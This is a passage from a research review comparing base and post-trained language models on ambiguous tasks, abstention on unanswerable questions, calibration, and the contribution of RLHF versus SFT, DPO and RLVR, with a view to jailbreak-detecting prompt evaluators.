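*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) compares models given different amounts of RLHF. The models answered questions that invite stereotyped answers, with and without an instruction to avoid bias. Those with at least 22 billion parameters could follow the instruction, and generally followed it better after more RLHF steps. This is one of the few early results that link a change to RLHF itself. But every model had received some RLHF, so the study doesn't show how models with RLHF compare to models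 without it. The instruction also told the models which fault to avoid.

*Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Large Language Models but Disappeared in ChatGPT* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested models on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, using new versions so that the models couldn't just recall the solutions. More capable GPT-3 models gave the tempting answer more often, whereas ChatGPT usually answered correctly. But text-davinci-003, also a tuned model, often gave the tempting answer, so tuning alone was not enough to prevent the error. The puzzles were of a well-known type and each had one right answer, so they were only partly unfamiliar and not ambiguous.

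Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* that instruction tuning can make models worse at learning from examples in a prompt. Some prompts contained examples with reversed labels, such as favourable film reviews marked "negative", so a model that learned from them would reverse its own answers. Large base models did this to a considerable extent, but instruction-tuned versions did it less and tended to keep the usual meanings of the labels. Tuning helped when the labels were meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar". The tuning, which was supervised and used no human comparisons, seems to have improved learning from examples only where the examples didn't contradict what the model already expected.

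### Adapting to examples and instructions

That distinction also appears in larger recent work with open models, whose developers publish both the base and the tuned version. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared three such pairs, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They assembled more than 90 tasks that require a model to adapt to something it could not know beforehand, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best, so an awkward format is unlikely to explain a poor result.

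On the tasks with a fixed set of answers, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved people's preferences between chatbot answers, which is close to what tuned models train on. But on eight ordinary tests of ability, tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2.

Tuned models often do worse, but the losses can be small. Accuracy in predicting answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for the Gemma pair and from 41.6% to 39.4% for the Llama pair. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models priors too strong for a few examples to override, but they did not test this.

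AmbiBench also requires learning from examples, and the largest tuned models did best on it. Size may explain part of the disagreement, since the models in the newer study are much closer in size to curie than to davinci. The tasks also differ, because one strict rule fits every label in AmbiBench, while a person's opinions only loosely predict each other. A strong expectation of a single right answer would help on AmbiBench and hurt on the survey.

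In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately produced a similar loss. They trained models towards one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group, then told the models to answer from the opposite side. The more one-sided training a model had received, the less often it could follow that instruction, even on topics left out of the training. The effect appeared with SFT, DPO and an RLHF procedure on Llama-3.1.

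Most of the failures occurred because the models didn't recognize which of two answers expressed the opposite view. They often chose wrongly even when asked only that question, although they had been good at it before. A little more training on that question alone restored much of the lost ability. The researchers constructed the preferences themselves and deliberately made the training one-sided. The experiment therefore shows that preference training can impair how models handle open questions about values, but it doesn't measure how much damage commercial tuning does.

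### Predicting people

The largest set of direct comparisons has 120 pairs from 23 model families. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used these models to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players bargain over a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a seller recommends products to a buyer, who gradually learns how far to trust the seller. The researchers gave each model the rules and the game so far, used its token probabilities to calculate the probability of each possible decision, and correlated these predictions with what the players did.

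Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. They also won by about five to one when both models received the same plain prompt, and again when both received the tuned model's chat format, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. The comparisons exclude cases where either model put too little probability on the available decisions or both models predicted badly. The 120 pairs could have yielded 480 comparisons across four types of game, so these filters removed about half.

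The advantage reversed in simpler settings. Tuned models won about four to one at predicting people's choices in one-round games, and about two to one for choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the long games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that tuning shifts models' predictions towards how people ought to behave. In one-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the standard game-theoretic solution. That solution predicts people's behaviour fairly well in those games, but poorly after several rounds, when people reward, punish and bluff.

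This is some evidence against the claim that tuning helps with new problems. Single-round games of this kind are common in textbooks and, as Shapira and colleagues note, in training data. Tuning helped on this familiar material but hurt when the model had to follow how a particular relationship had developed. Still, predicting players differs from playing well, since a model can understand a game perfectly and overestimate the people in it.

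### Sentences with two meanings and tasks with many answers

A model can also respond to ambiguity by giving different readings on different attempts. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, had Qwen models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English 50 times each and grouped the translations by meaning. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen3-8B gave the first reading 36% of the time and the second 46%. The tuned version gave the first every time, while the tuned version of the larger Qwen3-14B gave the second every time.

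Mo and colleagues measured the spread of meanings with entropy, which is zero when all 50 translations mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. Entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones in every model, and the gap was larger in base models. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 0.25 before tuning (1.32 versus 1.07) and 0.10 after (0.41 versus 0.31). Mo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models overconfident.

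A milder interpretation is also possible, because tuning reduced the spread for all sentences, including the clear ones. Ambiguity raised the entropy of Qwen3-8B by 23% before tuning and by 33% after, and on this dataset the percentage increase was larger after tuning in four of the five pairs. Tuned models evidently keep some sensitivity to ambiguity, though a user who sees only one translation would not know it. That user would get a slightly better translation on average from the tuned model, but the best of the 50 translations usually came from the base model.

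When asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, most tuned Gemma and Qwen models scored around chance if they answered immediately. Mo and colleagues did not ask base models the same question, so the results can't show whether tuning helped.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks in which settling on one answer is a mistake. It compares the Llama-3.1 base model, in two sizes, with four versions tuned using SFT, DPO and various mixtures. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and played the move that beat their most likely one. The score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so an unpredictable player would have scored zero. The larger base model scored -15, the version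 with SFT alone -21, and Meta's own tuned version -50.

Their poetry contest is closer to an ill-defined problem. The base model and two of the tuned models wrote four-line poems on everyday topics such as coffee and sleep, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and the most pleasant poem in none. When judges simply chose the poem they preferred, the base model won one of the four. Whether tuning helped therefore depends on what counts as a good poem. Each contest included only five poems per model, too few to measure the differences reliably.

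### Judging a text

Tests in which a model judges a text come closest to the job of a prompt evaluator. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), six open base models and their tuned versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some of the texts were chat messages that students wrote for the study and never published, so no model could have trained on them. The study measured discrimination, which is how well a model tells the two kinds of text apart, regardless of how readily it answers "AI".

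On average, tuning made models worse at telling AI text from human text, by 0.34 on a scale where zero is guessing. For a model that started at chance, a drop of that size would mean giving the AI text the higher "AI" score in about 40% of pairs instead of 50%. The base models were already poor at this, and some tended to give human texts the higher score. Simple word counts separated the two kinds of text well, so the texts contained enough clues to tell them apart.

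Tuning had the opposite effect on another task. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Several base models answered badly because of the negation, and tuning corrected their answers. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to one base model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on the students' chats it began rating human messages as more AI-like than the AI's. Training on a judgement can therefore improve it on one unfamiliar kind of text and worsen it on another. A prompt evaluator trained on last year's jailbreaks could have the same problem.

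Tuned models look better when the criterion is explicit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared seven pairs of base and tuned models on how well they applied written criteria to 300 test items. The base models scored at or below their tuned versions on nearly every mechanical rule, such as picking out items shorter than the median. For the less mechanical criteria, the answer key was the consensus of other tuned models, which may have favoured tuned models.

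### Calculating in an unfamiliar field

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, moved from school mathematics to clinical calculations, such as working out a dose or a risk score. They compared the base and tuned versions of eight open models, from 0.6 billion parameters to about a trillion, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 answers was correct. On the clinical problems, without worked examples in the prompt, the base version did better in six of the eight pairs. For Kimi-K2, the largest model, the base version scored 76.2% and the tuned version 70.1%.

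These results call for caution. Each of a base model's 20 answers had to start with a different token, while the tuned models' 20 answers were sampled at random. If a tuned model tends to repeat itself, this difference gives the base model more distinct attempts. Two unrelated base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, also have identical clinical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like an error in the table.

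Format probably matters as well. The tuned Llama3-70B solved about 58% of one set of school problems without worked examples and 91.5% with eight of them, though it presumably didn't learn arithmetic from the examples. On another set, the Qwen3-14B base model's lead shrank from 10.8 points to 0.8 when Munjal and colleagues marked the answers with a different program. The study shows that a large tuned model's advantage on mathematics can disappear when the prompt, sampling or marking changes.

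### Premises 1 and 2

The table classifies the tasks by the definitions given earlier. "New" is a judgement in most rows, because few developers publish their training data.

| Comparison | New? | Ill-defined? | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues: hidden rules | New task, familiar concepts | Underspecified at first | Tuned if very large, base at curie's size |
| Ouyang and colleagues: customers' requests | New instances | Mostly yes | Tuned |
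| Bai and colleagues: standard tests | No | No | Base if small, tuned or equal if large |
| GPT-4: exams | No | No | About equal |
| *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*: implied answers | At most new instances | Partly | Tuned on varied instructions |
| Ganguli and colleagues: avoiding bias | No | Partly | More RLHF (no base model) |
| Hagendorff and colleagues: trick puzzles | New instances | No | ChatGPT |
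| Wei and colleagues: reversed labels | New task | No | Base |
| Sorensen and colleagues: adapting to examples | New instances, some new tasks | Partly | Base more often |
| Dierking and colleagues: opposing values | New topics | Yes by default, less so once told which side to take | Models with less one-sided training |
| Shapira and colleagues: long games | New instances | Partly | Base |
| Shapira and colleagues: one-round games and lotteries | No | No | Tuned |
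| Mo and colleagues: translation | New instances | Ambiguous | Base for range, tuned for average quality |
| West and Potts: random numbers and games | No | No | Base |
| West and Potts: poems | New instances | Yes | Depends on the criterion |
| Laubrock: human or AI text | New instances | No | Base, though both were poor |
| Laubrock: negated statements | No | No | Tuned, or equal |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*: mechanical rules | New instances | No | Tuned |
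| Munjal and colleagues: clinical calculation | Possibly a new domain | No | Base in six of eight, with unequal sampling |

Premise 1, that tuned models do better on certain tasks, is true but weak. The same kinds of training make models worse at other tasks, and whether tuning helps or hurts can depend on the size of the model or the wording of the prompt. Counting rows would not give a fair overall score, because several of these teams looked for tasks on which they expected tuning to do harm, while developers have an incentive to advertise the tasks on which it helps.

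The argument works only if premises 1 and 2 are true of the same tasks. Both are true of three tasks that involve working out what somebody means: AmbiBench at the largest model size, implied answers, and customers' requests. All three results date from 2022. In the newer comparisons, tuning helps most clearly on tasks that are well-defined, familiar or both. Base models have the clearest advantage when a model has to depart from the usual answer because of specific information it has been given, such as one person's opinions or an opponent's earlier moves. On the two most open tasks, poetry and ambiguous translation, which kind of model does better depends on what the researchers chose to measure.

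There is less evidence about new problems, because most of the tests use new instances of tasks that may well have appeared in the models' training data. The students' chat messages are the material in the table most likely to be new, and tuning made judgements of their authorship worse on average. Most of the recent pairs are also far smaller than today's leading models, whose developers rarely release a base version. The AmbiBench results give some reason to expect larger models to gain more from tuning, but Shapira and colleagues found that the base models' advantage in long games grew with model size.

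None of these comparisons tests jailbreak detection. For that task, premise 1 is still an assumption.

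## Recognising a problem that cannot be solved as stated

Most of the comparisons so far scored models on their answers, but some ill-defined problems have no correct answer until somebody supplies more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. A model can sensibly respond by asking for the weight, declining to name a dose, or explaining how the dose depends on the weight. The paper counts all three as abstention, meaning not giving a definite answer.

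If RLHF improves reasoning on ill-defined problems, it should lead to more replies saying that a problem cannot be solved as stated, when that is true. The way developers collect preferences could instead make these replies less common.

### Why people may prefer a guess

Suppose a user asks how long a football match lasts. A model could answer "90 minutes", which is right for soccer, or ask whether the user means soccer or American football, which has 60 minutes of play. Of 100 raters comparing these replies, 70 have soccer in mind, and all of them choose the direct answer because it already contains what they wanted. Of the other 30, 15 also choose it because they find a question unhelpful. A reward model fitted to this 85 to 15 split scores the direct answer about 1.7 points higher than the question, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to guess. It does so even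 though the guess was wrong for 30 raters and asking would have let the model answer all 100 correctly after one more message.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) also use the word "football" to illustrate this problem in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspect that models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters judge a single reply without seeing how the conversation would have continued.

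Hedged answers can score badly too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the scores that a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, gave to three styles of answer: 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty, and -1.86 for answers that expressed doubt. If the scores of a plain and a hedged answer to the same question were this far apart, the reward model would predict that people choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Expressions of certainty also lowered the score, so the model did not simply favour confidence.

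### Asking for clarification

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how often people and models check that they have understood. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements in both versions.

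In the emotional support conversations, 3.1% of people's messages contained a clarifying question, but none of the messages from GPT-3.5, a tuned model, did. Follow-up questions appeared in 27.9% of people's messages and 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5's messages contained follow-up questions about as often as the teachers' did, but clarifying questions much less often (0.6% against 3.8%).

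To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and tested it ten times during SFT and ten times during DPO. They measured whether it asked questions and acknowledged messages at the same points in a conversation as people did. SFT had no measurable effect on this agreement, but DPO steadily reduced it. DPO used synthetic preference data, in which the preferred answers contained questions less often (13.8%) than the rejected ones (18.4%).

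Shaikh and colleagues found a similar decline in Llama 7B models trained on human preferences. Agreement with people fell by 39% after PPO, the closest of these procedures to RLHF in the strict sense, and by 42.5% after DPO.

Agreement can fall without a model asking fewer questions. The Mistral model asked clarifying questions in 0.5% of messages after SFT and 0.9% after DPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to check its understanding, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, far more than people did, but its clarifying questions still didn't come at the points where people asked theirs. If the people in these conversations are a good standard, preference training seems mainly to have made the models worse at choosing when to check.

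### Questions with a missing premise

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a researcher can remove a necessary fact and confirm that no single answer remains. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, built four sets of such questions. The simplest has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Another has 300 questions that each combine the story from one school problem with the question from another. In one, a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. The other two sets contain 582 school problems and 58 competition problems, each with one condition removed.

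On the school problems, Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary tuned model, abstained 44% of the time and used about 220 tokens per reply. S1.1-32B, the same model after SFT on worked reasoning, abstained 16% of the time and used about 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek R1, trained with large-scale RLVR, abstained 16.5% of the time. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained 55.7% of the time, the most of any model tested, so training a model to reason at length doesn't always make it abstain less.

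The reasoning models usually noticed that something was missing. On the school problems, R1 raised the possibility that the problem was unsolvable in 95.5% of its chains of thought, on average by the second step, and S1.1 did so in all of its own. The models then reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant, and in most cases answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. A low abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise an unsolvable problem, because the model may detect the gap and still answer.

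Other models can easily learn this habit. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on just 50 of R1's replies to the unsolvable formulas. Its replies to school problems became longer, and it abstained less often. This training was SFT, but they suspect that the habit begins in RLVR, where rewards for correct answers encourage a model to keep trying, with little to limit the length of its attempts. They did not test this explanation or compare base models with RLHF models.

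### Abstention after each stage of training

Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to separating the stages. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions have unknown or subjective answers, rest on false premises, concern events after the model's training, or lack necessary information. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

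The developers of Tulu 3 released versions of it saved after each stage, which made the following comparison possible:

| Size | Latest training stage | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Pretraining | 42% | 44% |
| 8 billion | SFT | 65% | 43% |
| 8 billion | DPO | 74% | 53% |
| 8 billion | RLVR | 75% | 51% |
| 70 billion | Pretraining | 50% | 49% |
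| 70 billion | SFT | 70% | 57% |
| 70 billion | DPO | 79% | 67% |
| 70 billion | RLVR | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised recall by 10 points at both sizes. The method was DPO, not RLHF, but both learn from comparisons between replies, so the result suggests that such comparisons don't always discourage abstention. Much may depend on whether the data include unanswerable questions with sensible replies marked as preferred. RLVR lowered recall only slightly.

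Tuning improved average recall but made it worse when the context lacked a necessary detail, as in the missing-premise problems, with a sharp drop during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few questions of this kind. Performance on such problems matters a great deal for the claim about RLHF.

Training models on long reasoning reduced abstention more. Abstention recall fell from 66% to 46% after Llama 3.3 70B underwent supervised fine-tuning on R1's reasoning, and from 71% to 43% after Qwen2.5 32B was trained to produce S1.1. Both models became more accurate on answerable questions. Giving S1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Instructions on when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, which suggests that they could already abstain more often than they did by default.

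### Calibration before and after tuning

A model can also express doubt as a probability. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a prompt evaluator gives 100 prompts a 90% chance of being attacks, but only 70 of them are, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. It gives another 300 prompts a 60% chance, and 180 of them are attacks, so the gap is 0. Its expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of prompts, which is (100 × 20 + 300 × 0) / 400 = 5 percentage points.

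Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If a tenth of all prompts are attacks, an evaluator that gives every prompt a 10% chance of being an attack is perfectly calibrated but can't tell attacks from other prompts.

In practice, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger than 5 points. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

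The early evidence linked overconfidence to RLHF in the strict sense. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a version trained with RLHF was badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so at 2.5 a split of 98% to 2% between two options becomes 83% to 17%. Since the same setting worked on all three tests, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information about which answers were doubtful.

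The base models had a related weakness. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one answer option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Some reluctance to reject a question as posed evidently comes from pretraining.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the same loss of calibration. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions, but post-training made the match much weaker. Post-training included RLHF, additional SFT data and rewards from models applying written rules, and OpenAI did not measure the effect of each separately.

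*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the effects of SFT and preference training by comparing one Mistral model at three stages. It reports that the model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The proposed explanation is that pretraining and SFT use a loss that is smallest when the model's probabilities match the data, whereas DPO does not use such a loss.

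The way people use tuned models can make their overconfidence worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been through post-training of several kinds, on a general-knowledge exam. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points of error. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on the measure of confidence.

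Asking a model to state its confidence does not reliably solve the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their tuned models about each possible answer, the percentages the models stated were worse than the probabilities they assigned to the token "true".

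### Rewarding questions and abstention

Developers can keep training models on preferences but change what the raters judge. Zhang and colleagues let the conversation continue before comparing replies. In the football example, each simulated user answers the clarifying question, and the model then replies again. Asking the question scores 100% because every user ends up with the right answer, while a direct answer, which guesses the meaning, scores 70%. If every user had meant soccer, both would score 100%, and the tie would go to the direct answer.

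They used such comparisons to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, and tested them on 1,960 search questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Llama 3 scored 31.5 after SFT on clarifying questions. It scored 30.9 after further training with an ordinary reward model, which judged single replies, and 36.5 after further training on the outcome of the conversation instead. The other two models also scored highest when trained on the outcome of the conversation.

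These models asked a clarifying question every time. A version that could choose between asking and answering was barely better than chance (53.7% against 52.1%) at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The simulated users also knew exactly which answer they wanted, whereas real users may be vaguer or lose patience.

Newer systems are better at deciding when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a system that asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) accounts for users' impatience by training a model with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions. The model isn't told the limit. The choice of question also matters. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained with SFT on incomplete software tasks often asked stock questions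 or requested details it already had. The paper uses reinforcement learning with rubric-based rewards to correct this.

Rewarding abstention is simpler when questions have known answers. Ordinary RLVR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess costs nothing. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

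$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

from answering. At 70% it expects 0.4 and should answer. At 30% it expects -0.4 and should abstain. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this puts the threshold at 50% for every question, however hard the training questions are.

The method can also fail during training. The algorithm compares several replies to the same question, and when the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score higher. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can teach a model to abstain on everything. All its replies then earn the same reward, so it stops learning. This problem seems manageable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

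These abstention rewards are all variations on RLVR. To use them on ill-defined problems, a developer would first have to decide which problems call for abstention. A model might then learn to match the developer's decisions instead of gaining a general ability to spot missing information.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Earlier in 2026, the three lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* belonged to two reasoning versions of Grok 4.20 (17% and 22%) and to MiMo-V2.5-Pro (25%). All three models are tuned, so tuning doesn't always lead to frequent guessing. The scores don't show which part of the training kept the rates low.

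A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost all questions. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The firm's main index therefore adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index score of 43, one point below the leader. Those figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and gave no definite answer to about 9%. Its high accuracy gave it a good score even though it answered wrongly, instead of declining, on most of the questions it didn't get right.

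AA-Omniscience questions have known answers. A model can do well on them by recognising gaps in its knowledge and still overlook that a different question lacks information needed to answer it.

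## Was it RLHF, or something else in the training

Kirichenko and colleagues could see which stage of training made Tulu 3 abstain more because its developers had released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each stage. Most comparisons have only a base model and a finished chatbot, which usually differ in much besides RLHF. These comparisons can show that tuned models do better on certain tasks (premise 1), but not that RLHF caused the difference (premise 3).

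### What else differs

The two models may not share the same pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data and checkpoints for every stage of training. Olmo 3.1 Think, a tuned model with 32 billion parameters, scored 80.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The institute's earlier tuned model of the same size, OLMo 2 Instruct, scored 4.6%. The institute changed both the pretraining and the tuning between these models, so anyone who compared Olmo 3.1 Think with the base version of OLMo 2 would credit tuning with gains that may have come from better pretraining.

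Base models also differ in how much instruction data they were trained on. Ettinger and colleagues ended pretraining with a midtraining stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text, which included instructions and written reasoning to prepare the model for tuning. Tuning therefore appears to have a smaller effect on such a model than on an older base model like GPT-3. RLVR makes the effect of tuning look larger. Most recent reasoning models have had RLVR, so we can learn little about human feedback from their lead over a base model in mathematics or code.

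Earlier exposure to test questions can produce gains that look like learning. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when midtraining data contain the test questions, spurious rewards, which are unrelated to whether an answer is right, can raise scores as much as true ones. The model can't have learned the right answers from such rewards. They add that correcting the prompt format can improve scores more than the reinforcement learning does.

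Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, searched Olmo 3's post-training data for passages that also appear in 15 tests. The overlap was 2% or less for nine tests and between 7% and 30% for the other six, which include IFEval and two sets of mathematics problems.

Jailbreak detection has the same problem. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a prompt evaluator called GuardAdvisor on about 200,000 prompts, more than 50,000 of them jailbreaks. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from one public collection, which also supplied the 800 jailbreaks in the test. The researchers kept the training and test prompts separate, so the 800 were new instances, but GuardAdvisor had trained on many similar ones. A base model without that training would be at a disadvantage whichever algorithm they had used to train GuardAdvisor.

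### The OpenAI models of 2022

ChatGPT's success started an early argument about how much RLHF contributes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in early 2023 that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and deserved most of the credit. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, disagreed. He pointed out that OpenAI's models had become significantly more capable in the meantime. He also thought that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

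Habryka doubted that SFT could have replaced RLHF so easily. He argued that good example conversations are hard to produce and give developers less control over details such as keeping a chatbot away from controversial statements. He saw support for this in Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which soon became known for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft built it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA also lacked RLHF but did not repeat themselves as Bing Chat did.

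The two were arguing about commercial success and good behaviour, not reasoning. On reasoning about unclear tasks, the evidence from that period favours Christiano, because text-davinci-002, which was trained without RLHF, beat people at finding AmbiBench's hidden rules. But human ratings had influenced both davinci models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Another participant objected that ordinary tests may miss the main benefit of RLHF, because average accuracy is a poor measure of how a model copes with people trying to break it.

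### Comparing checkpoints of one model

The remedy is to test successive checkpoints of a single model on the same questions. Suppose a team does this with a set of jailbreak judgements and gets the following invented scores:

| Version | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 58 | 18 |
| After SFT | 63 | 5 |
| After RLHF | 65 | 2 |

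RLHF added 2 points of the 25-point gap between the first and last versions. Putting examples in the prompt added 18 points without any training. A team that tested only those two versions might credit the whole gap to RLHF.

Real checkpoints show a similar pattern, although later stages sometimes contribute more. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results for Tulu 3, SFT produced about 70% of the gain in accuracy on answerable questions at both model sizes, and DPO nearly all the rest.

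SFT accounted for almost all the improvement of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Karouzos and colleagues report that the base model solved 56% on a single attempt, the SFT checkpoint 92%, and the final model 93%. SFT had left almost no room for DPO and RLVR to help. Models trained with RLVR directly after pretraining, without SFT, solved between 49% and 61%, about the same as the base model. On a wider set of tests, though, Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at every stage of Olmo 3 Think. They also say that the preference data improved its reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve. But those data were used for DPO, so the results from Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 don't isolate the effect of RLHF in the strict sense.

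Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, come closer to separating the effect of RLHF from that of other training. They started with an SFT version of GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it further with PPO against a reward model.

| Test | After SFT | After PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | +3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | +3.0 |
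| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 27.8 | 30.1 | +2.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | -0.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | -0.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | +1.6 |

The average gain of 1.6 points is close to the 2 points in the invented example. The 1.6 points may overstate the contribution of human preferences, because the reward model was also trained on labels that marked mathematics and code answers as right or wrong, and the two largest gains were in those subjects. The 2.3-point gain on GPQA is better evidence that the training carried over to other subjects, but the test has only a few hundred questions, so the gain is about a dozen answers at most.

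Hou and colleagues also found that test scores improved mainly early in training. More data kept raising the reward but barely improved the scores. Larger models gained less when the reward model stayed the same size, which is a reason to doubt that the small effect in this experiment would automatically grow in a leading model.

A training stage can also do harm that accuracy scores don't show. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of Olmo 3's answers by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and calculating how far apart they were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

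| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |

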